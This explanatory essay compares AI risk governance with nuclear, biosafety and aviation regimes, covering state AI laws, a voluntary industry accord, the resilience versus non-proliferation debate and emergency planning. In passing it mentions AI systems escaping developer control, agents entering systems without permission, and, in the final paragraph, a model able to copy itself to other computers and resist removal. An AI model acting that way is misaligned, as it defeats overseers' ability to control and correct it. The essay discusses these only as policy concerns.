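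California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The cause can be an AI system that helps with a CBRN weapon, carries out certain crimes or cyber attacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The MIT study's threshold for a catastrophe is 1 million deaths, 20,000 times higher than California's. Lawmakers could therefore justify the law without believing that AI might cause anything like a nuclear war. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

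The White House accord relies on AI companies to police themselves. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that six companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a court could not enforce it. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, answers to an organisation that the inspected government does not control.

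The comparison with weapons may have led the officials who drafted these measures to take AI more seriously, since they had read the 2023 statements. But lawmakers mostly chose reporting, testing and audits, which are common in finance and medicine, over the bans and inspections that governments use for weapons.

### Whether the nuclear analogy does harm

Critics of the nuclear analogy worry that it encourages secrecy, concentrates power and feeds an arms race. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for outsiders to find faults. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their staff will have the access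 that safety research requires.

However, a company can guard its model's weights as closely as a government guards a bomb design and still publish its test results and reports of accidents. Regulators mostly need the test results, which a thief could not use in place of the weights.

If governments allow only three companies to build advanced AI, thousands of other businesses will depend on those companies' models, and one flaw could affect all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. But three companies are easier to inspect than 300. Which effect matters more depends on whether the greater danger comes from many people misusing AI or from a few companies losing control of it.

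The nuclear analogy can lead people to opposite AI policies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This gives some support to the fear of an arms race. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same history to oppose such a programme, arguing that China would see it from space and try to stop it, and that it would need many Chinese researchers. The analogy can also support restraint, since the world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today, partly because of treaties.

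Some specialists prefer biology as a model for controlling AI. After voluntarily pausing some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, scientists agreed on safety rules for such work at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Laboratories now use four levels of containment, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms, and AI companies' capability thresholds work similarly. Like AI models, organisms are easier to copy and harder to detect than nuclear material, and they have more civilian uses. Containment is harder to apply to AI, because companies earn money by giving millions of people access to their models, whereas a laboratory can keep smallpox behind locked doors.

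In aviation, independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. Manufacturers and airlines then correct the faults, and flying has become very safe. Aviation also shows the danger of relying on companies to check themselves. Boeing's staff did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

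The aviation model suits AI failures that are frequent enough to learn from, such as agents entering systems without permission. Because it relies on learning from past accidents, it cannot deal with a failure that happens only once, such as an accident that nobody survives. Regulators could combine several models by investigating AI incidents as they do air crashes, screening for dangerous biological uses as laboratories do, and counting chips as the IAEA counts uranium.

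### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. They belong to the normal-technology camp and expect AI's effects to spread over decades. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean predictable or easy to manage. They favour resilience because officials cannot foresee every harm.

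They object that non-proliferation fails suddenly. If a government's main defence is to keep a model secret, one leak or a cheaper training method defeats it. Resilience relies on several defences instead. Against biological attacks, for example, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and improve the detection of outbreaks. These measures work whether a terrorist uses a chatbot or a textbook, and some also help in natural pandemics.

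Hendrycks and colleagues also support screening but believe attackers have the advantage. A virus can spread faster than scientists can develop a vaccine, and power grids and water systems may run software with known faults for years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that software developers can use AI to find those faults before attackers do. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, 88 per cent of respondents expected AI to significantly improve cyber defence, yet 57 per cent thought it would favour attackers in the near term. On biological and chemical weapons, 52 per cent thought AI favoured attackers, and only 12 per cent expected defence to keep pace.

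Delaying attackers and speeding up repairs work better together than advocates of either approach suggest. Suppose a new model can find faults in hospital software, criminals will have an equally good model in four months, and hospitals need 12 months to repair the faults. The hospitals will be exposed for eight months. Controls that delay the criminals by another four months would cut the exposure to four months. Enough money and staff to finish the repairs in six months would, without the controls, cut it to two. With both measures, the hospitals would finish two months before the criminals had the model, whereas controls without any repairs would only postpone the attacks.

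This example supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that governments should put more effort into resilience, since a short delay has little value without it. It does not support giving up controls altogether. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this in their later essay, where they write that restricting access might help in the short run, although they lean strongly towards resilience.

The disagreement is sharper over loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from loss of control a "speculative" risk, because the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. Astronomers faced the same kind of uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 and then ruled out an impact with better measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear war different because the uncertainty comes from future events that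 no measurement can settle in advance.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify waiting. The astronomers knew that better measurements would arrive years before the asteroid, whereas nobody knows whether researchers will understand loss of control before someone builds a system capable of it. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask anyone with a proposal what evidence would change their mind, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to act.

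Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, including encouraging companies to release open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can stop funding open models, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. Open release is therefore a weak choice unless careful tests have shown that the model is well short of dangerous.

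### Preparing without a ranking

Officials can approve many emergency precautions without knowing whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because these precautions are worthwhile whatever the size of the risk from AI. Suppose a plan for two-week failures of payment systems costs £20 million a year and would save £2 billion in each such failure. If storms and ordinary software faults together have a 2 per cent chance of causing one each year, the plan saves an average of £40 million a year, twice its cost. Any additional risk of failure from AI would increase that saving.

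Egan and colleagues recommend several AI-specific preparations for the United States. Officials, companies and outside experts would rehearse AI incidents together, review real ones, and write contingency plans so that the government could act quickly. They would also plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. Egan and colleagues argue that this would protect the AI industry as well as the public. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power for decades, and a badly handled AI disaster could set back AI in a similar way.

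The survey by the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that organisation is a bigger weakness than technology. Respondents thought the most significant gaps in defence were slow responses, unclear law and poor coordination. Governments can work on all three without waiting for better forecasts. For instance, an exercise might show within a day that no official has the authority to order a data centre to disconnect, and a legislature could then decide who should have that authority.

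Recovery plans can't help after extinction or a permanent loss of control, so preparing for those dangers means deciding in advance when to stop. The Federation of American Scientists recommends watching a few warning signs, such as how long AI systems can work without supervision and how much AI research they can do, and tying each one to a decision. For example, a government might commit to requiring outside approval for further training once tests show that a model can copy itself to other computers and resist removal. Officials would still have to use judgement to set the threshold, but they could do so before a crisis and explain their reasons in public.
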